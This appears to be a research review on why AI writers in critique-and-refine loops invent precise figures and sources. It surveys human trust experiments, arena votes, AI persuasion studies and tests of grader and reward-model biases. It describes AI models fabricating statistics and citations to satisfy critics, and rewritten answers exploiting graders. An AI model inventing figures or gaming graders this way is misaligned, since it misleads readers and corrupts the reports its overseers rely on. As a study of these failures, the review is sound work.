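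An expert critic in a critique-and-refine loop may therefore distrust a bare "47.3%" even without knowing the true share, as the theory in the previous section allowed. But the same critic may accept the number if the writer gives a plausible source for it, such as a survey, which the writer can also invent.

Laypeople don't always favor precise numbers either. *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* reports that adding decimal places to a health risk made people believe the estimate less. This estimate also came from a computer, so precision can make a computer's number less believable as well as have no effect. The risk calculator and DVD experiments measured different things, and together they don't support a general rule about numbers from computers.

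Budescu and Wallsten's congruence principle fits much of this evidence. *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty* describes it as the idea that people want as much precision as the subject can reasonably support. They expect a very exact estimate of the chance that an American man will live for a given number of years, because that is easy to calculate. They would probably reject an equally exact estimate of the chance of a "substantial drop" in unemployment "in the foreseeable future". A moderately vague answer would seem more credible there.

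The principle does little to protect readers of the clinic memo. A survey could measure the share of clinics that take online bookings to a decimal place, so "47.3%" looks natural. An invented forecast of bookings in ten years' time would be easier to spot.

Readers also differ in how they interpret confidence. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* finds that people who score low on a test of reflective thinking take high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tend to take it as a sign of incompetence. High scorers judge confidence less harshly when certainty seems possible. Readers might respond to exact numbers in a similar way, but these experiments concerned confidence, and a writer can give an exact number without claiming to be sure of it.

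The review *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* notes that sounding confident backfires once people can see how accurate the speaker was. In the earlier model, this corresponds to a higher chance that the critic notices an error. Most of the experiments that found an advantage for exact numbers gave participants no feedback on accuracy, and a critic that can't look anything up also lacks it.

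### Do people penalise an honest range?

Besides giving an exact or round number, the clinic writer can give a range or admit to having no figure, and people respond to these two options differently.

In the 11 studies of *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018), 4,806 people received advice about an uncertain event, then rated the advice or chose between advisers. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who called one outcome "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one who gave uncertain advice. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* mentions one exception, that people disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably".

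So people seem to think less of advisers who sound unsure of themselves, but not of advisers who express uncertainty about the event. Readers of the clinic memo should respond better to "between one third and two thirds" than to "I'm not sure how many", even though both come from the same knowledge.

In a larger follow-up, *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested whether people followed advice when money was at stake. They ran 12 preregistered studies with 17,615 people. In a typical study, participants predicted the total points in a football game and then saw a statistical model's prediction. Half saw only a best guess, such as 45 points. The others saw the same guess and were told there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. Participants then chose whether their own prediction or the model's would determine their bonus.

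Adding the interval made people about 3 percentage points more likely to follow the model. Of the ten sports studies, nine found an effect in this direction and five were statistically significant. The effect is small, but the sample is far larger than in any experiment described above. The result contradicts the idea that readers penalize writers for showing a margin of error.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this finding. First, the interval accompanied an exact guess and did not replace it, so participants lost no detail. The closest equivalent in the memo would be "about half, and most likely between one third and two thirds". Second, the benefit of an interval did not depend on the quality of the advice, and in some conditions the researchers had generated the advice at random. Readers who reward a range can therefore reward an invented range too.

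Yaniv and Foster, who proposed the trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, found people less tolerant of wide ranges. Zhang and Schwarz describe one of their questions, in which the true value was $22.5 billion and participants chose the better of two estimates. Eighty percent preferred "$18–$20 billion", which is wrong, to "$20–40 billion", which contains the true value.

Yaniv and Foster's 1995 paper includes a simple formula for such choices. If t is the true value, m the middle of the range and g its width, the loss from an estimate is

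L = |t − m|/g + α ln g,

where a lower loss is better and α is the weight the reader puts on narrowness. The first term measures the error relative to the width of the range, and the second penalises width. For "$18–$20 billion" the loss is 1.75 + 0.69α, and for "$20–40 billion" it is 0.38 + 3.00α. The wrong answer wins whenever α is above about 0.6.

The formula does not favour every narrow answer. Suppose the true share of clinics is 40%. An invented "47% to 48%" has a loss of 7.5, and "one third to two thirds" has a loss of 0.3 + 3.5α, so the honest range has the lower loss unless α is above about 2. People may forgive a narrow estimate that is slightly off, but not one that is far off for its width.

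But only someone who knows the truth can evaluate the first term. A critic who can't check the figure can judge only by width, and by that measure the narrower answer always looks better. Gaertig and Simmons add evidence that, at least for forecasts, real readers don't judge by width alone. They seem to understand that a football score is uncertain and give credit to someone who admits it. It is much less clear whether they would do the same for a statistic that somebody could have looked up, and the congruence principle suggests that they would not.

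### How people choose the detail of their own answers

People usually round numbers when left to themselves. Mason and colleagues looked at 356 opening offers that executives and business students made in classroom negotiations. Almost all had one or two significant digits, such as $500 or $9,200, and none was specified to the dollar. Since exact offers tend to draw milder counteroffers, these negotiators may have missed an advantage.

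The most detailed account of how people choose a level of precision comes from memory research, where Goldsmith and colleagues proposed that people give the most precise answer that passes a minimum level of confidence. Someone who isn't confident enough to choose between 1986 and 1987 as the date of an event might say "the mid-eighties". A writer that followed this rule would fabricate precision only if it misjudged what it knew.

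Ackerman and Goldsmith found that this was too generous. People also want to be informative, so they have a minimum level of informativeness as well as confidence. People who know the subject reasonably well can find an answer that meets both, but those who know little can't, because an answer vague enough to be safe, such as "some time in the last 300 years", would sound absurd, and any answer that sounded sensible would be a guess.

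In their experiments, people caught in this conflict could be as vague as they liked, but they often gave the more precise answer despite their doubts. When they were allowed to answer "don't know", they tended to do so to avoid the conflict.

This is probably the most useful human result for understanding the clinic memo. A critic who rejects "many" and asks for a precise statistic demands a more informative answer without giving the writer any more information. If the critic also treats "no figure is available" as a failure, the writer loses the reply people use when they can't be both informative and confident. People in that position give answers they don't have enough confidence in, without intending to deceive. The experiments don't show that a language model works the same way, but they suggest that a critic could reduce invention by making clear that "don't know" is an acceptable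 reply.

Research on eyewitnesses goes further because the interviewer insists on an answer. Zaragoza, Payment and colleagues (2001), in *Interviewing Witnesses*, showed people a film clip and then asked them about things that had never happened in it. For example, they asked where a character had been bleeding, although he hadn't bled. Participants had to answer even if they were guessing, so they knowingly made something up. The interviewer then either responded neutrally or told them their answer was correct.

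Being told that a forced guess was right made people more likely to remember the invented detail as something they had seen in the film, and more confident about it. One to two months later, they were also more likely to bring it up on their own when describing the film.

The sequence resembles a bad round of critique and revision, in which a critic demands a detail, the writer invents one, and the critic approves it. The comparison has limits, since a language model doesn't form memories of a film between drafts. But in a loop like Self-Refine, the model's input for each revision includes its earlier drafts and the comments on them. By the third round, that input includes "47.3%" with an approving comment and no record that the number began as a guess. A person using the loop would see the same text and have even less reason to doubt the number.

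## How people rate AI answers that contain more claims and citations

The experiments on precise numbers changed only one figure in a message at a time. People who use AI models usually judge whole answers, which differ in length, detail and sources at once. Votes on public websites show which answers people prefer, and persuasion experiments show which ones change their opinions. Both suggest that people reward answers for containing more material and that many readers don't notice when the extra material is false or irrelevant, though experts seem more demanding.

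### Separating citations from length

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed votes from a public website of the same name. Visitors typed in a question, read answers from two anonymous AI models, and voted for the answer they preferred. Almost all the models could search the web. The site collected 12,652 votes between March and May 2025.

Simply counting how often the answer with more citations won would be misleading. A strong model might win because it reasons well and also happen to cite a lot, and a long answer has room for more citations. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the strength of competitors from records of who beat whom. Researchers extend it by adding terms for the differences between the two answers:

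P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D)), where D = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Each z is the difference between the answers on one feature, such as the number of citations, usually measured in standard deviations. Each γ is the weight that best fits the votes. If two models are equally strong and answer A is one standard deviation higher on one feature, A has a 50% chance of winning when the weight is zero and a 55% chance when it is 0.2.

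On Search Arena, people tended to prefer answers that were longer and had more citations. Length had a weight of 0.334, which corresponds to a 58% chance that people prefer the longer answer, and the number of citations had a weight of 0.209. Length mattered less when people wanted to look up a fact, with a weight of 0.156.

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, modeled length and citation count together and found that each still predicted votes across the full data. But in 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited at least one news source, citation count no longer made a significant difference, possibly because the sample was much smaller or because having some citations matters more than having many. The quality of the news sources made no significant difference either.

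Miroyan and colleagues also examined whether citations supported the claims they were attached to. For about 800 conversations, an AI model read the cited pages and labelled each one as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so an irrelevant citation helped an answer almost as much as a supporting one. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. The irrelevant citations were often subtly wrong, for example because the source was only loosely related or the claim went slightly beyond what the page said, and a reader would have to open the page to notice.

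These are correlations from a small part of the data. A longer answer has room for more citations of every kind, so length may account for some of both weights. Length less easily explains why the two weights are nearly equal, because voters who noticed irrelevant citations should have marked answers down for them.

### Researchers are less impressed by citations

In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a similar site for questions about scientific literature. The first voters were 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training. Both models received the same 30 passages from papers and wrote answers in plain text, which reduced differences in sources and formatting. The analysis covers 20,832 votes.

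| Feature of the answer | Weight on Search Arena | Weight on SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |

On SciArena, an unsupported citation lowered an answer's rating about as much as a supported one raised it. A critic would have to score citations the same way for honest answers to win.

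The researchers who voted still wanted detail. Zhao and colleagues studied 100 comparisons in which voters had judged both answers poor or had voted against one of the best models. Common failings included missing detail, such as mechanisms and figures, and claims that conflicted with the cited papers. So these readers may well object to "many small clinics" as much as anyone, but they are more likely than others to object to a figure that isn't in the source.

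Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons. They separated the total number of citations from their diversity (how evenly an answer draws on different sources) and controlled for each answer's length and amount of unique content. A one-standard-deviation increase in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in total citations lowered it by 3.5 points.

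The study uses mostly the same votes as SciArena, so it does not independently confirm SciArena's results. The effect of citation count changed from slightly positive to slightly negative, which shows how much such weights depend on what else is in the model. The safer conclusion is that researchers gave little credit for the number of citations alone.

Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in a second dataset, ResearchQA, which had only 169 usable comparisons by PhD-level annotators. Diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 11.7 points, while the total number of citations lowered it by 6.5 and mismatched citations lowered it by 10.1. A citation was mismatched if it appeared in the text but not in the reference list, or the reverse. Annotators could spot this without opening a source, so the penalty doesn't show that they checked whether sources supported the claims. An invented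 reference that appeared in both places would not count as a mismatch.

### Expertise, task and ease of checking

The difference between the two sites could come from the voters or the questions. A researcher may recognise that a cited paper doesn't support an answer's claim. On SciArena, people asked about findings in the literature, so a wrong citation is close to a wrong answer. On Search Arena, only 19% of questions were factual lookups, and many asked for recommendations, analysis or creative writing. No study has changed the voters while keeping the questions constant, or the reverse.

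*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated how much they trusted the answers. The answers came with no citations, one or five, and the links were either relevant or taken at random from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did. Random citations earned less trust than relevant ones. Participants checked citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%, and those who checked tended to trust the answer less.

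Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment with 4,927 US adults, using answers from Google's AI Overviews. Adding broken, invalid or invented references raised trust as much as adding valid ones. The increase was larger among people with less education, which fits the idea that expertise offers some protection against this effect.

The two experiments gave different results on whether bad references reduce trust, perhaps because the faults were not equally visible. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, hovering over a citation showed its web address, and an address taken from another question would often look wrong immediately. If that explanation is right, readers penalise faults they can see at a glance, as the ResearchQA annotators did with mismatched references, and miss those they would have to open a page to find.

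Li and Aral also tested colour highlighting that showed how confident the AI was in different parts of an answer. The highlighting reduced trust whether the confidence was high or low. This is less encouraging for honest writers than the advice experiments described earlier, in which adding a range made people slightly more willing to follow a prediction. Coloured text may draw attention to the possibility of error in a way that a range does not.

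### More claims change more minds

Votes show which answer people like, whereas *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured whether answers changed opinions. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or supplying lots of high-quality facts and evidence.

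GPT-4o extracted 466,769 fact-checkable claims from the models' messages, and a version of it with web search rated the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. Two professional fact-checkers did both tasks by hand for 198 messages. Their claim counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87, and their accuracy ratings correlated with the search-enabled version's at 0.84. All 198 messages came from one model, so the check is less informative about the other models.

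Supplying information was the most persuasive strategy. It moved opinions by 10.6 points compared with the control group, while a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3. Across the eight strategies, each extra claim per conversation was associated with a further 0.30 points of attitude change. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but with only eight strategies, the 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99. An instruction to supply information may also change the tone or structure of an argument, so the extra claims may not explain the whole effect.

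Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who talked to either an AI model or a human persuader without being told which. The human persuaders included championship debaters and professional fundraisers. In the first experiment, AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

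The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its advantage over debaters with extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. This restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together, but when the researchers put words and claims into the same statistical model, claims had the stronger association with persuasion.

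After coaching, the debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation but were not significantly more persuasive. At 0.30 points per claim, though, the expected gain would be only about half a point, too small for this experiment to detect reliably.

Most of the persuasion was temporary. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

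### What happened to accuracy

The 2025 experiments included instructions to supply information, which are similar to a critic's request for more facts. With these instructions, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other strategies, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

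Multiplying GPT-4o's averages gives a rough estimate of how many accurate and inaccurate claims a reader received. Although the instruction asked for high-quality facts, it raised the number of inaccurate claims from about 2 to more than 9, while the number of accurate ones about doubled, from 8 to at least 15.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict which replies would change opinions, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With two open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and added about one claim per conversation, while the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. The loss of accuracy was small, but it occurred even though the reward model was not trained to favour false claims. A critique-and-refine loop that keeps its highest-scoring draft selects in a similar way. Training the same two models to imitate persuasive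 conversations instead raised accuracy by 4.9 points and barely changed persuasion.

Being false doesn't seem to make a claim more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims, as one might expect when a model is asked for more claims than it has facts to support.

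People didn't seem to discount the false claims. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the average number of claims with the average attitude change across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The count of all claims explained 89% of the variation between groups, while the count of accurate claims explained only 75%. If people had been ignoring the false claims, the accurate count should have been the better predictor. The gap is weak evidence because there are only 13 averages and the two counts overlap heavily. But individual ratings are consistent with it. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up".

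Opportunities for unsupported claims may also be growing. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused the earlier persuasion prompt with a newer model and found 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the 2025 experiments. The newer model is the most obvious reason, but the studies also differed in other ways.

### From claims to exact figures

The number of claims in an answer does not measure its precision. Changing "many small clinics" to "47.3% of small clinics" makes a sentence more precise, but it may not change the number of claims, depending on whether the fact-checker counted the vague version. Adding a second vague claim raises the count without adding precision. The accuracy scores are also too coarse to detect much fabricated precision, since any claim rated above 50 out of 100 counted as accurate. If the true share of clinics were 45%, an invented 47.3%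 might well pass.

One experiment by Miroyan and colleagues comes closer to testing the effect of detail itself. They compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on a general chat site, and turned off the citations. Voters preferred the search version for factual lookups. Its answers contained exact dates, figures or specifications more often (54% versus 41%), but that difference could be due to chance. Details found on the web are also probably more accurate than details recalled from memory, so these voters may have been rewarding accuracy.

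People can vote for an answer without believing it. Someone might prefer an answer with eight links because it gives them more places to look, even if they doubt half of what it says. Likewise, a person who supports a policy more strongly after a conversation may not believe any particular claim made in it. This distinction matters less for training, because a reward model trained on votes learns to predict which answers people choose, whatever their reasons.

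*Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (Ando and Harada, 2026) found that people judged sentences containing numbers to need a citation 61.9% of the time, slightly more often than sentences that Wikipedia editors had marked "citation needed" (58.7%). A reader of the clinic memo who sees "47.3%" may therefore want a source for it. The Search Arena votes suggest that many ordinary readers would be satisfied if the writer cited a real survey of clinics that never mentions online booking, though a health services researcher who knew the survey probably would not be.

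## Tests of whether AI graders prefer specific answers to true ones

Tests of AI graders mostly use answers that researchers have written or altered for the purpose, unlike the votes in the previous section. The usual test pairs an answer that is better on substance with a worse one that has a superficial cue, such as a confident tone. The researchers count how often the grader picks the worse answer.

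Graders make mistakes without any cue, so the count needs a baseline. If a grader picks the better answer in 80 of 100 plain pairs, and 12 of those verdicts become wrong when the cue is added, the cue has reversed 15% of its correct verdicts. A stricter method also has the grader judge the plain pairs twice and subtracts the verdicts that change between the two runs.

An invented figure in the clinic memo could combine three cues that graders respond to differently. "47.3%" adds specific detail, "according to a national survey" adds authority, and leaving out "I'm not sure" removes a hedge.

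### Specific detail

In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) gave the name "concreteness bias" to AI graders' tendency to find answers more credible when they contain numbers, technical terms or references to authorities. They looked for patterns in the mistakes of several graders, then wrote more examples to test whether each pattern held. They kept the longer answer in each pair to at most twice the length of the shorter one, because larger differences began to sway their grader.

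The concreteness test had only 14 pairs, each shown in both orders. GPT-4o chose correctly in 26 of the 28 judgments, GPT-3.5 in 17, and Prometheus 2 7B, a model trained specifically for grading, in 13. Two of the four reward models made no mistakes. The test shows that some graders had this weakness in 2024, but it is too small to rank them reliably, because misjudging one pair in both orders changes a score by 7 percentage points.

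Another test in the same collection, closer to the clinic memo, uses requests that leave out something essential, such as the text to be summarised. The grader compares an answer that points out the gap with one that invents the missing content. GPT-4o preferred the honest answer in 13 of 26 judgments, no better than guessing, and Mixtral 8x7B did so only once.

Training could make this worse or better. A small Llama 3 model preferred the honest answer in 16 of the 26 judgments, but in only 9 after training on about 268,000 existing preference examples. The drop could be partly chance, but it is consistent with the concern that ordinary preference data teaches graders to favour any answer over an admission of ignorance. When Park and colleagues added 8,504 examples of polished answers with serious errors to the training data, the number rose to 24. The added examples did not help a reward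 model, which went from 14 correct judgments to 12.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger test, with 362 pairs of answers for concreteness. Starting with pairs that people had already judged, Gemini 2.0 Flash removed specific detail from the answer people had preferred and added it to the other, keeping the rest as similar as possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked each new pair, and the researchers kept only those where it still agreed with the original human preference. Two people reviewed 12 of the concreteness pairs and found that the rewriting had worked in all of them.

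The table gives the share of each grader's correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewriting. It also includes a similar test in which the worse answer sounds more confident.

| Grader | Type | Specific detail | Confident tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | General model | 1.4% | 9.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General model | 1.7% | 5.9% |
| o4-mini | General model | 5.6% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General model | 10.0% | 11.6% |
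| GPT-3.5 Turbo | General model | 45.5% | 35.3% |
| Prometheus 7B v2.0 | Trained to grade | 68.6% | 68.4% |
| Auto-J 13B | Trained to grade | 75.1% | 45.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 8B) | Reward model | 7.9% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Base RM-RB2 | Reward model | 38.2% | 20.6% |

Specific detail reversed about five of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts, but about 175 of Auto-J's. A developer who uses a small specialised grader to save money may therefore get a critic that specific detail misleads far more often.

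The test has two weaknesses that could push the results in opposite directions. The rewriting removes detail from the better answer, and some of that detail may have been useful, so a grader that switched wasn't always wrong. The filter could also hide some of the bias, because it discards any pair in which the added detail changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's own preference. The researchers drew 500 pairs for each cue and kept 362 for this one, but they may have dropped some of the others because the rewriting changed which answer was actually better.

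Zhou and colleagues also trained graders on pairs in which the worse answer carried a cue. Across all twelve biases they tested, this training reduced a small Qwen grader's share of reversed verdicts from 26.9% to 10.8%, compared with 20.7% for the same training without these pairs. They did not report the improvement for specific detail separately, and using more of these pairs tended to make this grader worse at general grading tests.

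*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search for biases in AI graders. The model rewrote wrong answers to make them more appealing. When a grader chose one of these answers, the model analyzed the grader's explanation and proposed a bias that would account for the mistake. The researchers then tested each proposed bias on 620 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, in which one answer is objectively correct and the other is subtly wrong.

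One bias they found in Qwen3-8B is a preference for answers that look more precise, even when the precision is wrong. They call this "accuracy bias", a confusing name because the bias is nearly the opposite of a preference for accuracy. Rewriting the wrong answers to exploit it raised the grader's error rate from 36.7% to 46.4%. On knowledge questions the rate rose from 39.9% to 51.0%, no better than chance. On mathematics it rose less, from 27.9% to 32.1%, perhaps because the grader could work out some of the answers.

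This doesn't show that graders favor precision in particular, because rewriting the wrong answers to be more elaborate raised the overall error rate to 46.8%, and rewriting them to exploit a preference for length raised it to 43.5%. Precise-looking detail may be just one of several ways to make an answer seem thorough.

The method also accepts a bias if the error rate rises at all, even from 36.7% to 37.1%, which could easily be chance. Because the rule is so lenient, the few large effects are more informative than the long list of biases. For the smallest grader, for instance, the list includes a preference for fabricated detail when the right answer is that the information isn't available, but also a preference for simpler explanations.

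### Invented authority

A made-up source could make a made-up figure more convincing. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, a catalogue of twelve grader biases, Ye and colleagues (2024) tested whether fake sources change a grader's verdict. They had GPT-4-Turbo invent a book reference, a web address or a quotation from a famous person, then attached it to an answer. They described the result as a tendency to give more credit to statements backed by authorities, regardless of the evidence.

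They measured the share of verdicts that stayed the same, so a grader that distrusted the citations would have looked as biased as one that trusted them. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), who reran most of the catalogue in October 2026, report in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* that most of the citations in the released data also appear to belong to other questions.

Lukassen and colleagues generated new citations for 150 questions and attached them to the worse answer in some prompts and the better answer in others. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of verdicts for the answer with the citation.

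| Grader | Citation on the worse answer | Citation on the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +12 | +6 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | −13 | −14 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −36 | −32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −19 | −36 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −14 | −39 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −22 | −38 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −22 | −36 |

Only GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded the fake citations. Every other grader penalized them, including GPT-4o, which was also a grader in the 2024 study, so newer models can't fully explain the different result.

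This result seems encouraging for honest writers, but it may not apply to more plausible fabrications, because some of the citations were absurd. In one, Nelson Mandela supposedly said in a 1994 interview that the last step of the process would be that "The bird leaves its nest". A grader that rejects this might still accept an invented but ordinary-looking survey of clinics. The result also contrasts with the experiment described earlier, in which invented references raised people's trust as much as valid ones.

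The graders may also be suspicious of citations in general. Lukassen and colleagues ran the same tests on eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. A fake citation on the worse answer raised the median model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, but one on the better answer cut it to 41%. Lukassen and colleagues note that only a test with real citations could show whether avoiding cited answers is a mistake. If graders treat real and invented sources alike, they penalize a writer who cites a real survey as much as one who invents a survey.

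Zhou and colleagues also tested references, but added them only to the worse answer. This reversed 3.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts and 28.2% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. A low rate could mean that a grader ignores references or that it penalizes them.

### Missing hedges

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested how five reward models treat an answer that begins with an expression of doubt, such as "I'm not entirely sure". They first set out how an unbiased reward model should rank the possibilities, if it is capable of the task. With r for the reward, C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one and U for added uncertainty, the ranking is

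r(C) ≥ r(C + U) ≥ r(I + U) ≥ r(I).

Stating an answer directly should raise its score if the answer is correct and lower it if the answer is incorrect. A confident error is worse than a doubtful one because it is more likely to mislead the reader.

This ranking also implies when a writer should hedge. Suppose hedging a correct answer costs a points of reward, hedging an incorrect one gains b points, and the answer has a chance p of being correct. Hedging raises the expected reward when

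(1 − p)b > pa, which means p < b/(a + b).

If a and b are equal, the writer should hedge whenever the answer is more likely wrong than right. The clinic writer should therefore hedge, because "47.3%" has at most a 5% chance of being right.

The reward models didn't follow the ranking. All five significantly preferred a direct incorrect answer to a hedged incorrect one, so b was typically negative and a writer could expect a lower score for hedging, whatever the chance of being right. When the researchers added uncertainty to the correct answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it over incorrect ones fell by an average of 22.6%. This is a serious problem for developers who use reward models to train other models, because it discourages those models from admitting doubt.

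Fein and colleagues could correct much of this without retraining. A reward model converts a text into a long list of numbers, h, and then converts h into a score. The researchers averaged these lists for hedged answers and for direct ones, took the difference, and scaled it to length one to get a direction p that represents hedging. (This p is a list of numbers, not the probability above.) They then removed that direction from every answer before scoring it:

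h_new = h − (p · h)p.

The correction significantly reduced the bias in all five models. Afterward, the models preferred the direct version of an answer when they had ranked the plain answers correctly, and the hedged version when they had ranked them wrongly. They apparently had some information about their own reliability that their general bias against hedging had hidden. The correction did not significantly reduce accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models.

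The size of the hedging penalty probably depends on the text. Zhou and colleagues tested three of the same reward models and found that making the worse answer sound more confident reversed only 6.3%, 7.0% and 20.7% of the models' correct verdicts. The measures aren't directly comparable, but one likely reason for the milder effect is that a hedge takes up most of a one-line answer and very little of a longer one. A memo with one cautious sentence might therefore lose less than the 22.6% figure suggests.

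Fein and colleagues tested statements of doubt, but not ranges. If reward models react like the people in the advice experiments described earlier, they would not penalize a range such as "one third to two thirds". A model that follows the ideal ranking could still score "I'm not sure, but 47.3%" above a bare "47.3%", even though the hedged figure is just as precise and invented.

### Do better graders resist these cues?

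Zhou and colleagues conclude that graders that reason before giving a verdict are more robust, citing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. Their results for specific detail support this only weakly. Kimi-K2, which they do not list among the reasoning models, had the lowest reversal rate, and DeepSeek-R1's was about seven times as high. Across all twelve biases, the four models performed similarly, reversing between 10.2% and 12.4% of their correct verdicts. General ability could explain these results as well as reasoning does.

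A comparison within one model is more informative, and there reasoning seems to help a little, depending on how the grader learned it. When Zhou and colleagues trained a Qwen grader to give its verdict without written reasoning, the cues reversed 14.3% of its correct verdicts. The figure fell to 10.8% when they first taught it to reason using examples from GPT-4o, but only to 14.1% with examples from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

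Newer graders can also overcorrect for length. Lukassen and colleagues found that padding the better answer with redundant sentences made all five of their 2026 graders less likely to choose it, but made GPT-3.5 Turbo more likely to. Fein and colleagues similarly found that several recent reward models were worse at picking out a correct answer when it was long. Fein and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove an earlier preference for length may have created the opposite bias.

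Penalizing padding does not discourage invented percentages, because "47.3%" is shorter than almost any honest alternative. It could even lower the score of a writer who gives a range and explains where it came from.

### The missing control

The strongest graders resisted specific detail in pairs where the other answer was better in some way they could detect. Zhou and colleagues counted only verdicts that a grader had got right before the rewriting, so the grader could usually tell the two answers apart. A critic reading the clinic memo can't tell whether 47.3% is right, so precision may be the only difference it can judge by. A low error rate in these tests doesn't show what a grader does when it can't tell which answer is accurate.

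The tests also change much more than numbers. Park and colleagues' definition combines numbers with terminology and references, and the rewriting in the two 2026 studies can change the emphasis or reasoning of a whole answer. The grading instructions that Lukassen and colleagues took from the 2024 catalogue also list "level of detail" among the qualities to consider, alongside accuracy, so a grader that favours the more detailed answer is partly following its instructions.

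A cleaner test would use a fact the grader can't know and vary only the figure in the sentence. Suppose an unpublished survey found that 41.6% of small clinics take bookings online. The test needs four versions of "___ of small clinics take bookings online".

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | "41.6%" | "57.3%" |
| Range | "Between 30% and 50%" | "Between 50% and 70%" |

Comparing the two exact figures shows whether the grader can detect a false one. Comparing the exact true figure with the true range shows how much credit it gives for precision alone. The most important comparison for the clinic writer is between the false "57.3%" and the true range. If the grader prefers the false figure, and does so about as often as it prefers the true "41.6%" to the same range, it is rewarding precision regardless of truth.

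Researchers would need to repeat this test with many facts, show the answers in both orders, and include a version that says no figure is available. They could then give the grader the survey and see whether it still prefers the false figure. This would show whether the grader can't check the figure without a source or doesn't check it even when it has one.

None of the tests of specific detail described here makes this comparison. Fein and colleagues' hedging test has the most similar design, since it adds a hedge without changing the answer. Some of its questions are arithmetic problems, so a right and a wrong answer may differ only in a number. But a capable reward model can solve these problems, and neither number is more precise.

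## Experiments that demand information the model does not have

A grader's preference for precision does harm only if the writer makes up figures. Researchers can test whether a model does this with single requests instead of a loop, by asking for something it can't know and varying how they ask.

The ideal request would be for an exact statistic that no source could provide. *Telling FIBS* (2026) includes a set of these. In one, someone thinking of investing $50,000 in a subscription box business for pet products asks what share of customers stay for six months, and wants "hard numbers" to show a business partner. This closely resembles the clinic critic's request. But the set is designed to test methods of detecting deception, and it pairs replies that decline to give figures with replies that invent them, so it doesn't show how often a model would invent a figure unprompted. The experiments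 that do measure invention use requests for other information, such as the mood of a crowd or a patient's level of pain.

### The same question in prose and on a form

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave thirteen models social media posts with counts of likes and replies, but not the text of any reply, and asked how people were reacting. One post had 12,400 likes and 870 replies. The post and the question stayed the same, and only the format of the answer changed:

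- two to four sentences of prose
- a form in which every field also accepted "insufficient evidence" or a blank
- a form with required fields and no such option, which asked for a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote.

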